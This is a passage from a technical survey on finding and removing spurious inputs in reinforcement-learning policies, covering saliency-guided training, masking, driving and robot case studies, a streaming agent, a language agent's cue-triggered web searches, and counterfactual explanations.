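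Importance scores alone would not have separated the core inputs from the spurious ones here. When the survey measured how much PPO relied on each of the 12 inputs, the importance was spread across both kinds.

Deleting inputs lowered the score on the heavy pole in training conditions, where CausalPPO scored 346 and PPO scored 490, a difference of 29 per cent. This is probably because the task is harder to learn without a hint, not because CausalPPO lacked information. The four core numbers describe the cart and pole completely, and PPO's score shows that the heavy pole can be balanced for longer. More training or different settings might close the gap.

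### Saliency as a training signal

In images, the same pixels can show something useful in one frame and something irrelevant in the next, so a fixed list of inputs to delete doesn't work. In *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) use the agent's own saliency maps during training to decide which pixels it should depend on. Their method, SGQN, extends algorithms that learn the action value Q. In their experiments, they add it to soft actor-critic (SAC), in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates Q.

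The method first computes a saliency map of Q by guided backpropagation and turns it into a mask M that keeps only the highest-scoring pixels. Typical settings hide 95 to 98 per cent of the image, which leaves about 140 to 350 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 by 84 frame. It then adds a penalty to the critic's usual loss:

L_C = average of [Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a)]²

If the critic estimates 10 from the full image and 7 from the masked one, the penalty is 9. The critic can reduce this penalty by basing its estimate on the pixels the mask keeps.

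A separate loss trains the layers that process the image. The method blends the frame with a random photograph, and an added network predicts from the blended image which pixels the saliency map of the original frame would keep. The network can predict these pixels well only if the layers preserve information about them despite the photograph.

Bertoin and colleagues tested SGQN on five tasks from the DeepMind Control Generalization Benchmark, which include making a simulated figure walk and catching a ball in a cup. The agents trained for 500,000 steps with a plain background. The easy test replaced the background with videos, and the hard test also replaced the ground and removed shadows. SGQN averaged 906 in the easy test and 748 in the hard one. The next best method in the hard test was SVEA, which trains the critic on both clean and altered images. It averaged 836 in the easy test and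 468 in the hard one.

They also tested the two additions separately:

| Average score | Training background | Hard test | Share kept in hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 126 | 23% |
| SAC with the masking penalty | 781 | 362 | 46% |
| SAC with map prediction | 940 | 375 | 40% |
| SGQN (both) | 938 | 747 | 80% |

SGQN also learned the original tasks much better than SAC, so part of its advantage is unrelated to distractions. But a policy trained with map prediction alone, which did just as well as SGQN on the training background, kept only 40 per cent of its score in the hard test. Adding the masking penalty therefore made the policy less dependent on the surroundings.

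The method could increase the critic's reliance on a shortcut like the timer in Sonic. If the critic relies mainly on the timer, the timer's pixels are among the most salient, so the mask keeps them and the penalty trains the critic to depend less on the rest of the screen. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that SGQN depends on the early saliency maps being reasonably good. The benchmark hardly tests the risk of reinforcing a shortcut, because a background that never changes in training can't predict which action is right. Shadows are closer to a shortcut because they move with the body, but the hard test changes them together with the ground and the background, so it can't isolate their effect.

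### A mask learned from reward

*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023) places a small network called the Masker in front of the actor and critic. The Masker produces a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel of a frame, and the policy receives the frame multiplied by these numbers. The Masker learns from the critic's prediction error, without a loss of its own. It adds about 0.2 per cent to the number of parameters, compared with about 25 per cent for SGQN.

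The critic's error rises if the Masker hides something needed to predict reward, so the Masker has a reason to leave such pixels visible. A reason to hide anything else comes from changing the training images. MaDi also trains on frames blended half and half with random photographs. The same situation then appears with many different backgrounds, and the critic can predict its value more consistently if the Masker darkens them. Results from the hard test, averaged over six tasks, confirm that the Masker needs this variation:

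| | Without the Masker | With the Masker |
|---|---|---|
| Original frames only | 175 | 183 |
| Blended frames as well | 481 | 664 |

The Masker added 8 points alone and 183 when the training images varied, which suggests that it would not hide the Sonic timer. Blending leaves the timer's digits partly visible, and the timer helps predict reward in training, so hiding it would raise the critic's error. MaDi is designed to remove distractions, which don't help with prediction even in training.

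Grooten and colleagues define a distraction as a pixel that can take any value without changing the best policy or its action values, and they conclude that such pixels are safe to mask. This conclusion holds only for masking one pixel at a time. Changing a single pixel of a large ball rarely changes the best action, so every pixel of the ball could meet the definition, but masking them all would hide the ball. The trained Masker avoids this problem because it learns from whole masked images.

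Grooten and colleagues also tested MaDi on a real robot arm with a camera at its tip, which had to find a red circle on a monitor. When videos played behind the circle, the reward per step near the end of an episode was 0.74 with MaDi, 0.47 with SVEA and 0.32 with SAC. MaDi's reward without videos was 1.95, so the videos still reduced it by more than 60 per cent. Its masks darkened less of the picture than in the simulated tasks. They suggest that seeing the whole screen may help the robot to orient itself, in which case some of the background was useful.

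In the easy test, MaDi averaged 863, SVEA 845 and SGQN 778. These figures conflict with those of Bertoin and colleagues. For example, when the task was to spin an object with a simulated finger, SGQN scored 956 in their experiments but 592 in the later comparison. Grooten and colleagues ran the older methods with the benchmark's default settings and point out that SGQN is sensitive to the share of pixels it hides, which may explain the difference. The two sets of results therefore don't establish which method is better.

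### Asking people which regions to ignore

When a shortcut works throughout training, saliency and reward can't reveal it, but a person can often recognize it. *ViSaRL* (2024) guides reinforcement learning from images using human saliency, the parts of an image that people consider important. Records of where people look while performing a task could serve the same purpose.

A standard way to turn such information into a training penalty comes from image classification. Each input gets a number mᵢ, which is 1 if it is irrelevant and 0 if it is relevant. A method called "right for the right reasons" then minimizes

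loss = prediction error + λ‖m ⊙ ∇f‖² + β‖θ‖²

where ∇f contains the gradients of the output with respect to the inputs, θ contains the network's weights, and λ and β set the strength of the penalties. The middle term penalizes the network for responding to irrelevant inputs. For gaze, one could set mᵢ close to 1 wherever people rarely looked.

The repair is therefore limited by the record of where people look. A person may glance at the timer out of curiosity, or notice an approaching car without looking straight at it. A good policy may also need information from places that people ignore. Mott and colleagues' Space Invaders agent, for example, monitored two empty spots beside its ship to detect bullets.

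Gradients are also an unreliable training signal. For the car that brakes whenever the dashboard light is brighter than 0.5, the penalty would be zero in every training frame, because the light is always fully on or fully off. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalizing the largest gradient within a distance ε of each example:

max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

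Here ξ changes only the irrelevant inputs. If ε is greater than 0.5, the search reaches the brightness at which the car's response changes, and the penalty is no longer zero. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, so researchers try random changes, follow the gradient uphill or compute an upper bound.

Test errors were 20 per cent lower than with earlier methods that use such annotations, and accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher on average. Annotating a fifth of the training examples was enough to reduce reliance on shortcuts. All of these tests used image or text classifiers. Policies are harder to correct this way because their actions determine which situations they encounter, and the annotations may not cover those situations.

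The gradient penalty that Xing and colleagues use to get clearer maps has a similar form but would not remove a shortcut, because their new policy also learns to copy the original's actions. If the original relies on a timer, the new one should too. They mention that expert annotations could replace the blur maps. If the annotations marked the timer as irrelevant, the penalty would train the policy not to respond to the timer, while the copying would train it to choose actions that depend on the timer.

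### Blinding a trained network

Designers can also try to remove an input inside a trained network, without retraining it. Researchers tested this in 2020 with CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and buzzsaws. They trained a PPO agent for about two billion steps, and it failed only about one level in 200.

The researchers looked for object detectors in the third of the network's five image-processing layers. They used non-negative matrix factorization to group the layer's channels into a few features, then looked at the image patches that activated each feature most strongly. Some features corresponded to buzzsaws, coins or enemies moving in a particular direction. They then measured how much each feature contributed to the value function. To check their interpretation, they edited the network's weights by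 hand to make the agent blind to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels.

| Percentage of levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
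| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits were well targeted. Blinding the agent to buzzsaws made it hit them about 34 times as often and had no measurable effect on other failures. Blinding it to enemies moving left also increased failures from enemies moving right, but enemies can change direction, so some of those enemies may have been moving left when the agent needed to react.

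The last row shows that the blinding was incomplete. Making buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.8 percentage points, while the edit raised it by only 12.4, or 39 per cent as much. The researchers increased this share to about 50 per cent by repeating the procedure before the agent's other abilities suffered. They conclude that the network had ways to detect buzzsaws other than the feature they had found.

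The agent needs to see buzzsaws, so the experiment was a test of the interpretation rather than a repair. It still implies that someone who tries to remove a shortcut by editing out the feature a saliency map highlights may leave much of the policy's reliance on the object intact. The only way to find out is to compare the edited policy with the original when the object is invisible. Deleting an input before it reaches the network avoids this problem, provided nothing else in the observation carries the same information.

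### More levels instead of fewer inputs

The CoinRun researchers also trained agents on a fixed set of 100 levels. These agents completed almost every training level but only 62 to 64 per cent of new ones. In the agent they examined, the value function rose smoothly during a level, which suggests that the agent had memorized how many steps remained. The features behind this estimate focused on irrelevant background objects, like the clouds and textures highlighted in Sonic.

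| Training levels | New levels completed (two agents) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 62%, 64% |
| 1,000 | 75%, 73% |
| 10,000 | 98%, 97% |
| 100,000 | 99%, 99% |

Training on more varied levels works even if no one has identified the spurious input. With only 100 levels, a background object can reveal how close the coin is, but it stops being a reliable cue if it appears at many different distances from the coin in other levels. The agent also keeps all its inputs, so it loses no useful information. But variety only weakens shortcuts that depend on what varies. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle would still follow the ball even with thousands of new backgrounds.

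Networks trained on a greater variety of levels were also easier to understand. Two researchers independently judged whether each of eight features consistently picked out the same kind of object and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. On average, they accepted 20 per cent of the features in agents trained on 100 levels and 84 per cent in those trained on 100,000. These ratings are rough, since for one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5 per cent and the other 8.75 per cent. The researchers consider the link between variety and interpretability highly unproven.

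If the link is real, features are hardest to interpret in agents with narrow training, which are also the most likely to have learned shortcuts. Even so, the maps showed that the 100-level agent was using the background, which was a useful warning.

### When a repair fails

If a policy still fails after the designer removes an input and retrains it, it may have switched to another proxy. This is likely if the retrained policy performs as well as before in training but fails under the same change. In Sonic, for example, covering the timer left the moving clouds in view as another possible proxy. The designer then has to compute new saliency maps, because the old ones describe the policy before retraining. Removing several suspected inputs at once saves time but increases the risk of removing the last source of useful information.

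A lower score in the original game suggests that the policy has lost useful information. The driving network's history, for example, could have helped it estimate its speed. But as the heavy pole shows, the policy may only need more training. If possible, the designer should check whether the remaining inputs still determine the right action. If they don't, a better fix is to restore the removed input and vary the training situations so that the shortcut stops working.

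Scores can't reveal faults in the reward like those in Kangaroo and Ms. Pac-Man, and removing inputs can't correct them. To find such faults, the designer has to measure the intended outcome separately from the reward, for example by counting how often the Kangaroo agent reaches the top floor.

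## Cases from driving, networks, robots and language agents

Outside games, researchers have looked for misused inputs in driving networks and robots trained by imitation, and in a video-streaming agent and a language agent trained by reinforcement learning. Only one of the six projects described here used importance scores to find inputs that were harming a policy's performance and then hid them from the policy. In the other five, researchers noticed a pattern of failures, changed the scene, planted the cue themselves or found no harmful input.

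### Filtering an attention map for steering

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to predict how sharply a human driver was turning from video taken through the windscreen. The network divides each frame into 200 cells and gives each cell an attention weight. Because the attention layer has to pass on anything that might matter, it also highlights trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. Kim and Canny filtered out such regions as follows:

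1. Enlarge the grid of attention weights to the size of the frame and smooth it.
2. Scatter 500 points over a run of consecutive frames, more densely where the weights are high.
3. Group nearby points into clusters and drop isolated points.
4. Draw an outline around each cluster and set every pixel inside it to zero.
5. Run the network again, and delete the cluster from the map if masking it has no effect.

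This test discarded 62 per cent of the highlighted regions in one set of recordings and 58 per cent in another, so most of the regions highlighted on the unfiltered map had no measurable effect on steering. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports a similar problem with another driving network, whose ordinary attention maps were "vague and verbose" and did not make the network easier to interpret.

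Kim and Canny call the discarded regions spurious in the sense that the network does not use them. A shortcut like the brake light does affect the output, so it would stay on the filtered map. The filter changed only the map shown to people, not the network.

The paper's introduction describes the test as setting a region's attention weights to zero, but its method section describes setting the pixels to zero. Blackened pixels create a new dark shape and can shift attention elsewhere, so the two versions could give different results. The method section also measures a loss of accuracy, not just any change in steering. If hiding a billboard brought the steering closer to the human driver's, the test would delete the billboard from the map even though the network was wrongly relying on it. Because the test masks one region at a time, it could also discard both lane markings if either alone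 is enough to steer by.

The attention layer did not make predictions noticeably worse. On one set of recordings, the average test error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention, compared with 2.54 degrees for a comparable network without it. These errors were measured on recorded drives, so they cannot show how the network would handle a car by itself.

### The car that stays stopped

Kim and Canny left out all frames in which the car was stationary. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, showed what can go wrong when a policy learns from such frames. They trained policies in a driving simulator to copy an automated expert. Each policy received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "take the next right".

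In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stays still in the next frame. If it waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the camera takes 10 frames a second, the rule "don't accelerate if the speed is zero" matches the expert in 299 of 300 frames. Once stopped, a policy that follows this rule never sets off again, because its own inaction keeps the speed at zero. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

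They identified it by counting the episodes that failed because the car had not moved or tried to accelerate for at least 8 seconds before time ran out, without computing any importance scores. The share of these failures grew as training data increased from 2 to 100 hours, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. Extra hours of similar driving add many frames of waiting and few new reasons to start moving. More data weakens a shortcut only if it adds situations in which the shortcut fails, as the additional levels did in CoinRun.

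A direct test would be to give a policy a false speed reading while the vehicle is stopped and check whether the vehicle starts moving. Without such a test, the evidence that the policies relied on the speed input is indirect.

The policy needs the car's speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake, so the researchers kept that input and also trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the speed from the picture. To do this, the network has to notice things like open road, bends and traffic lights, which the policy can then use instead of relying only on the speed reading. An episode counted as a success if the car reached its goal in time without a serious collision.

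| Episodes completed | Without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Training town, empty | 92% | 97% |
| Training town, regular traffic | 72% | 83% |
| Training town, dense traffic | 28% | 42% |
| New town and weather, empty | 66% | 90% |
| New town and weather, regular traffic | 54% | 56% |
| New town and weather, dense traffic | 13% | 24% |

The repair helped in every condition, although the gain of 2 points in regular traffic in the new town is no larger than the spread between repeated runs. These rates combine all types of failure, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from cars that would otherwise have remained stationary. Some episodes with the repaired policies still ended with the car stationary.

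### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learn mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations, which often come from a few similar-looking rooms. The book-pulling robot described earlier had learned from such demonstrations to link its choice of movement to the background colour.

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, suspected the same kind of shortcut in π₀, a large vision-language-action model, and in Diffusion Policy, an imitation method that starts with random movements and refines them step by step. They tested each policy on a real two-armed robot before and after a repair, with 20 trials per condition.

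| Success rate before → after | Familiar scene | New lighting | Extra objects | New background | New table texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, picking up a toy | 40% → 70% | 35% → 70% | 30% → 65% | 5% → 85% | 5% → 85% |
| π₀, folding clothes | 60% → 80% | 50% → 80% | 45% → 75% | 10% → 85% | 10% → 85% |
| Diffusion Policy, picking up a toy | 55% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 70% | 0% → 85% | 0% → 85% |

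The repair changes the training data without removing anything from the input. An image editor alters the first frame of a demonstration, such as by replacing the background. A video generator then applies the new look to the whole recording from every camera angle. It preserves the outlines of the original scene so that the robot's recorded movements still match the video. As a result, the background no longer predicts the movement.

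Tong and colleagues argue that too much synthetic video can do harm, so before training they measure how consistent the combined images are and use the result to choose the proportion. By this measure, equal amounts of real and synthetic data were best. In a separate test of predicted cloth-folding movements, robustness was 56 at that ratio, on a scale where the unrepaired policy scores 0. It was 60 with twice as much synthetic as real data, 37 with three times as much and 54 with four times as much. They interpret the dip as the point where training becomes unstable, but it could also be chance, since robustness recovered at the next ratio.

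The original policies clearly depended on how the room looked. They may have used the background to choose their movements, or they may have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The distinction matters less for this repair than for masking, because training with varied backgrounds helps in both cases.

The comparison also lacks a control policy trained on the same amount of additional data with the backgrounds unchanged. Success rose in the familiar scene too, which suggests that part of the benefit did not come from breaking a shortcut. However, the gains were much larger with new backgrounds (75 to 85 points) than in the familiar scene (15 to 30 points).

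### Editing the robot's camera image

A designer who can't retrain a large robot policy can change what it receives. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, do this with a method called BYOVLA, short for "Bring Your Own Vision-Language-Action Model":

1. Give the first camera image and the instruction to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that can interpret images, and ask which objects and background areas are irrelevant to the task. A second model finds their pixels.
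2. Blur one irrelevant object at a time, or add noise to an irrelevant background area, and measure how much the policy's planned movement changes.
3. If the change exceeds a threshold, paint the object out of the image or recolour the background area. Otherwise leave it alone.

The sensitivity score of a region r is

Δ(r) = average of ‖a − ã‖

where a is a planned displacement of the robot's hand based on the original image and ã is the corresponding displacement after the change to r. The average covers the planned steps and, for policies that choose movements partly at random, several samples. The threshold was 2 millimetres for objects and 1 millimetre for backgrounds.

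BYOVLA combines two separate judgements. GPT-4o estimates whether the task needs a region, and the sensitivity score estimates whether the policy uses it.

The first test of BYOVLA used Octo, a policy with 93 million parameters, which had to put a carrot on a yellow plate in a toy kitchen. Octo succeeded in 67 per cent of trials in the uncluttered kitchen. Adding an orange, a towel, a knife, a cup and a doughnut lowered its success rate by 40 per cent, and BYOVLA restored it to the original level across 30 trials. With yellow tiles behind the stove, BYOVLA raised the success rate by about 25 per cent.

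Painting out every irrelevant object worked less well than painting out only those that affected the policy. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo was trained on cluttered scenes, so a completely cleared kitchen was unlike its training data. When they replaced the sensitivity score with a version of Grad-CAM, performance did not recover. In the example they show, Grad-CAM missed most of the objects that affected Octo. Few studies directly compare scoring methods by how useful they are for a repair, and this comparison covers only a Grad-CAM design based on a single layer of the network.

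The advantage of selective editing did not carry over to OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter policy, when the task was to put an aubergine in a pot. Clutter lowered its success rate from 100 to 60 per cent. BYOVLA and the version that edits every irrelevant region both raised it by 20 to 25 per cent. GPT-4o often failed to detect the pot lids on the stove, which may be why neither version restored full performance. With 15 trials per method, a single trial changes the success rate by almost 7 points.

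Octo's scores also contain noise, because its planned movements vary at random even when the image stays the same. If two samples from the same image differ by 1 millimetre on average, a region with no influence would still score about 1 millimetre, half the threshold for objects. Comparing movements sampled repeatedly from the original image would show how much of a score is noise.

Editing the image does not fix the policy, so the method has to run for every new scene. The researchers usually chose the regions once, at the start of each trial, because repeating the check at every step gave no benefit in these static scenes. Repeating it might help in changing scenes, but the scoring and editing took about 2 seconds, while Octo normally runs 13 times a second. The researchers also made sure that the added objects did not affect the path the arm had to take. In an ordinary kitchen, a glass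 between the hand and the carrot is irrelevant to the instruction, but removing it from the image could make the robot knock it over.

### Which observations a streaming agent uses

*Cracking Open the Black Box* (Dethise, Canini and Kandula, 2019) examines Pensieve, a reinforcement learning agent that chooses the quality of streamed video. Before downloading each four-second chunk, Pensieve picks one of six bit rates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. Its reward increases with picture quality and decreases when playback stalls or the quality changes.

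Pensieve receives 25 inputs: the network speed and download time for each of the last eight pieces, the size of the next piece at each of the six bit rates, the amount of video in the buffer, the previous bit rate and the number of pieces left. The researchers used LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each decision, to score these inputs for 6,816 decisions. The previous bit rate received 37.7 per cent of the total weight, the buffer 18.4 per cent and the latest network speed 15.4 per cent. No other input averaged more than 2.8 per cent.

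They checked these scores by replacing the other 22 inputs with their average values, all at once. The agent's performance stayed very close to what it was with all 25 inputs. Replacing the 22 together also accounted for inputs that can substitute for one another.

Dethise and colleagues suggest that a simpler agent could do the same job and would take less time to train, but they did not train one. The unused inputs seem to be redundant, not misleading, so deleting them would save computing time without correcting a fault. All the tests used a single video, so the sizes of the next piece followed the same sequence each time. An agent that streams many different videos might need the inputs that this one did not use.

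Counting the agent's actions showed that Pensieve almost never chose two of the six bit rates, 1,200 and 2,850 kbps, even when the network speed suited them. It alternated between higher and lower rates instead. On simulated networks with a constant speed, the agent lost no more reward when the speed was near one of these two rates than at other speeds, which suggests that avoiding them was not a fault.

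Some of the LIME scores remained unexplained. The latest network speed had little weight when it was between 1,000 and 1,600 kilobits per second. The researchers wondered whether the agent acts by default as if the speed were in this range, but they could not confirm it.

### A text cue that triggers a web search

In the earlier example from *Spurious Tool Use*, a language agent searched the web when a mathematics problem came with answer tags. The agent was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available 7-billion-parameter model, and could search the web or run Python code. Its training set contained 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, and its reward depended only on the final answer.

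In separate training runs, the researchers attached one of three cues to every factual question: a label naming a made-up web index, a tag reading "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these cues indicates whether a question requires a search. They then gave the agents mathematics problems with and without the cue, taken from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and GSM8K, a set of simpler problems that the agents had not trained on.

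| Search rate, without cue → with cue | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| Reference tag | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

Agents trained without any cue served as controls. Adding a cue to their test problems raised their search rate by at most 1.8 points, so the larger increases came from the link between cue and search in training.

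These paired prompts are counterfactual tests of a cue that the researchers had planted. The researchers computed no importance scores, so the study doesn't show whether attribution would have found the cue. Someone who didn't already know about the cue would have to suspect it before they could test for it this way.

Someone who checked only the final answers could easily miss this shortcut. With the web index label, the agent searched far more often on GSM8K, but its accuracy fell only from 84.4 to 83.0 per cent. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4 to 81.6 per cent on GSM8K and from 57.4 to 48.8 per cent on DeepMath. The same instruction lowered the controls' accuracy by 5.2 points on DeepMath but did not change it on GSM8K, so over half of the agent's loss on DeepMath may come from the instruction itself.

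Attaching cues that suggested programming to the mathematics problems did not produce a similar habit of running Python on factual questions. The researchers propose that a cue becomes linked to a tool only once the agent can use the tool well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent during training, while accuracy on mathematics hardly changed. When they attached the programming cues to factual questions instead, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points, so the meaning of the cue seems to matter too. More capable agents may plausibly be more prone to shortcuts, but the evidence here comes from one task that the agents learned and one that they did not.

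The habit also depended on how consistently the cue appeared with search questions during training. On DeepMath, the answer-tag instruction raised the search rate by 21.7 points when all the training examples containing it were search questions, by 11.7 points when 80 per cent were, and not at all when 70 per cent were. Adding counterexamples to the training data might therefore be enough to prevent the shortcut, although the exact threshold is uncertain because each condition had only one training run.

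The researchers left the cue in place and changed the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the reward function subtracted 0.5 points for each unnecessary call. A correct answer earned 1 point, so a correct answer with two unnecessary searches earned 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with no unnecessary searches. After training with this penalty, the search rate on mathematics problems was at most 0.3 per cent with any of the three cues, and accuracy did not fall. The reported results for these agents cover only mathematics, where searching is never necessary, so they don't show whether the penalty also discouraged useful searches on factual questions.

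### How far single cases can be trusted

A case study can establish that a particular policy depends on an input if the researchers change only that input. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) works through six typical questions about why an agent behaves as it does and argues that observation alone can answer none of them. The paired prompts come closest to changing only one input, while the evidence about the stopped cars comes mostly from observing their failures.

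These cases can't show how common such faults are, because researchers don't choose what to study at random. Dethise and colleagues studied Pensieve mainly because its developers had shared their code and trained model. Hancock and colleagues chose realistic distractions that would weaken the policies, so performance might drop less in a typical kitchen. Studies that look for a shortcut and find none are also probably less likely to be published.

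Chance differences between training runs make it hard to judge a repair from a single before-and-after comparison. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same driving policy 12 times with different random seeds and report that success rates in traffic could vary by up to 42 per cent. Of two policies that differed only in their seed, one collided more often and the other tended to stop for no reason. If a designer had also changed an input between those two runs, the change would have seemed to cause the stopping.

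Few studies retest a policy after repairing it, and those that do usually test it narrowly. Neither Kim and Canny nor Dethise and colleagues had a repaired policy to test. *Spurious Tool Use* retested each agent with the cue from its own training, so a different cue might still trigger needless searches. Tong and colleagues tested more broadly, changing the lighting, objects, background and table for a real robot, but only in two tasks on one type of robot.

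## What a saliency map leaves out of the reason for an action

Suppose a Pong policy receives d, the height of the ball relative to its own paddle, and outputs one logit for moving up and one for moving down. A policy with the logits (d, −d) moves toward the ball, while one with the logits (−d, d) moves away from it. When the ball is 2 units above the paddle, masking it sets d to 0 and changes each logit by 2, so the saliency score, half the squared change in the logits, is ½(2² + 2²) = 4 for both policies. The score is d² in every frame, so the two policies always have identical saliency maps. Yet in this frame the first policy moves up with a probability of 98 per cent, and the second moves down with the same probability.

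An observer could tell the two agents apart because they move in opposite directions. But a third policy, with logits (|d|, −|d|), moves up whether the ball is above or below the paddle. At d = 2, it has the same map as the chasing policy and makes the same move, so watching this frame would not distinguish them. They behave differently only when the ball is below the paddle.

Gajcin and Dusparic object that saliency maps explain an action only through the features of the current observation, and leave out causes such as the agent's plan, its current goal and outside events. In more detail, a map leaves five questions open:

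- How does the policy use the input, and in relation to what?
- Does the input affect this action, or only the estimated value of the situation?
- What does the agent remember, and what does it expect to happen next?
- Why did it choose this action and not a particular alternative?
- Which goal do its actions serve?

### How the policy uses an input

The height d relates two objects, and a map shows objects without their relations. Let b and p be the heights of the ball and the paddle above the middle of the screen. One policy has the logits (b − p, p − b) for moving up and down, and another has (b + p, −b − p). With b = 3 and p = 1, both move up. For both policies, replacing the ball's height with 0 gives a score of 9, and replacing the paddle's height with 0 gives a score of 1. If the paddle rises to 4, the policy that subtracts moves back down towards the ball, but the policy that adds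 keeps going up. The real Pong agents posed the same problem. Their maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, but the agents failed once the opponent was invisible.

A saliency map can also highlight an object without showing which of its properties the agent responds to. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in randomly generated mazes. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to it. This preference for colour over shape could not have been predicted from a map of a training maze, because the line's colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

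Counterfactual states address this gap by showing what would have to change for the agent to act differently. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, define one as the current frame with a minimal change that makes the policy choose another action. In one of their Space Invaders examples, the agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if one enemy were missing. Their method generates such frames with several networks:

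1. An encoder compresses the frame, and a discriminator tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from the result. The encoder learns to defeat the discriminator, which removes information about the action.
2. A generator learns to rebuild the frame from the compressed version and the action probabilities.
3. After training, the researchers give the generator different action probabilities, and it draws a similar frame to match them.

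In a user study, people without machine learning expertise were better at identifying a flawed agent when they saw these frames than when they saw similar frames from the real game or no explanation. The flawed agent could not see one kind of object. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) point out in *GANterfactual-RL* that this fault is relatively easy to reveal, because the generated frames only have to change other objects and leave that kind unchanged.

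One weakness of the method is that its training does not directly require the agent to choose the new action in the generated frame. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows an unconvincing example from Ms. Pac-Man, where the generated frame is supposed to show when the agent would move left, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from it. The survey found only five methods that explain agents with counterfactual states.

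Huber and colleagues treat the task as image translation, like turning a picture of a horse into one of a zebra. They group frames by the action the agent chose, then train a network to convert frames from one group into another. They tested it on three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards: the game's normal points, points only for eating power pills, and a point for every step survived. The generated frames helped people work out the agents' strategies better than the study's other explanations did. However, the network learns to make frames that a classifier imitating the agent assigns to the intended action, so a designer should still run the agent itself on each generated frame to check that its action changes.

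Generated frames may also fail to separate a spurious input from the real one. The generators are trained on ordinary play to produce realistic frames. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so a generator that moves the ball will probably move the paddle too. The agent's action may then change, but the frame won't show which object caused the change. Moving one object by hand avoids this problem.

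### This action or the situation in general

Like the queen in the earlier chess example, an input can change how much reward an agent expects without favouring any action. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a grid world in which an agent has to pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small risk of a large penalty. Suppose the agent can cross the ice or go round it, with these invented action values:

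| | From speed | From ice penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the ice | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Go round | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The agent crosses because it gains 4 in speed and loses 3 in expected penalties. If seeing the lock nearby added 2 to the speed values of both actions, a value map would highlight the lock, but the choice would stay the same.

Reward decomposition, a method by Juozapaitis and colleagues that Gajcin and Dusparic summarize, uses this breakdown. It divides the reward into meaningful types c and learns a separate action value Q_c for each, so that Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a). To explain a choice between two actions, it subtracts one action's components from the other's and shows only the most important reasons for and against. In the study mentioned earlier, reward bars of this kind helped AI newcomers describe an agent.

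Reward decomposition requires a reward that divides into meaningful parts, and Zuo and colleagues note that not every environment has one. Even where the reward does divide this way, the components show what the agent expects to gain but not which inputs led it to expect this. A car that brakes because its brake light is on could have the same expected safety benefit as one that brakes because it sees a pedestrian. Reward decomposition can therefore complement a saliency map in the search for spurious inputs, but can't replace it.

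### Memory and expected consequences

In the same grid world, an agent may turn right because it picked up the blue key several steps ago. If the key isn't visible in the current frame, an agent with the red key could receive the same frame and turn left. A saliency map of that frame can't show what caused the difference, because the frame is identical in both cases.

Blur maps change only the current frame, so *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* includes a separate preliminary test of memory. The researchers shrank the agent's stored memory by 1 per cent and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, it changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, while in Space Invaders the pattern was less clear. The researchers caution that the policy may be most sensitive to any disturbance at those moments. The test also doesn't show what the agent remembers, only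 when memory matters.

The reason for an action can also be an advantage that comes later. The best-known opening move in Connect 4, a game of lining up four stones, is to play in the centre column. The advantage of this move appears only many moves later, and the board is still empty when it is made, so a saliency map has no stones to highlight.

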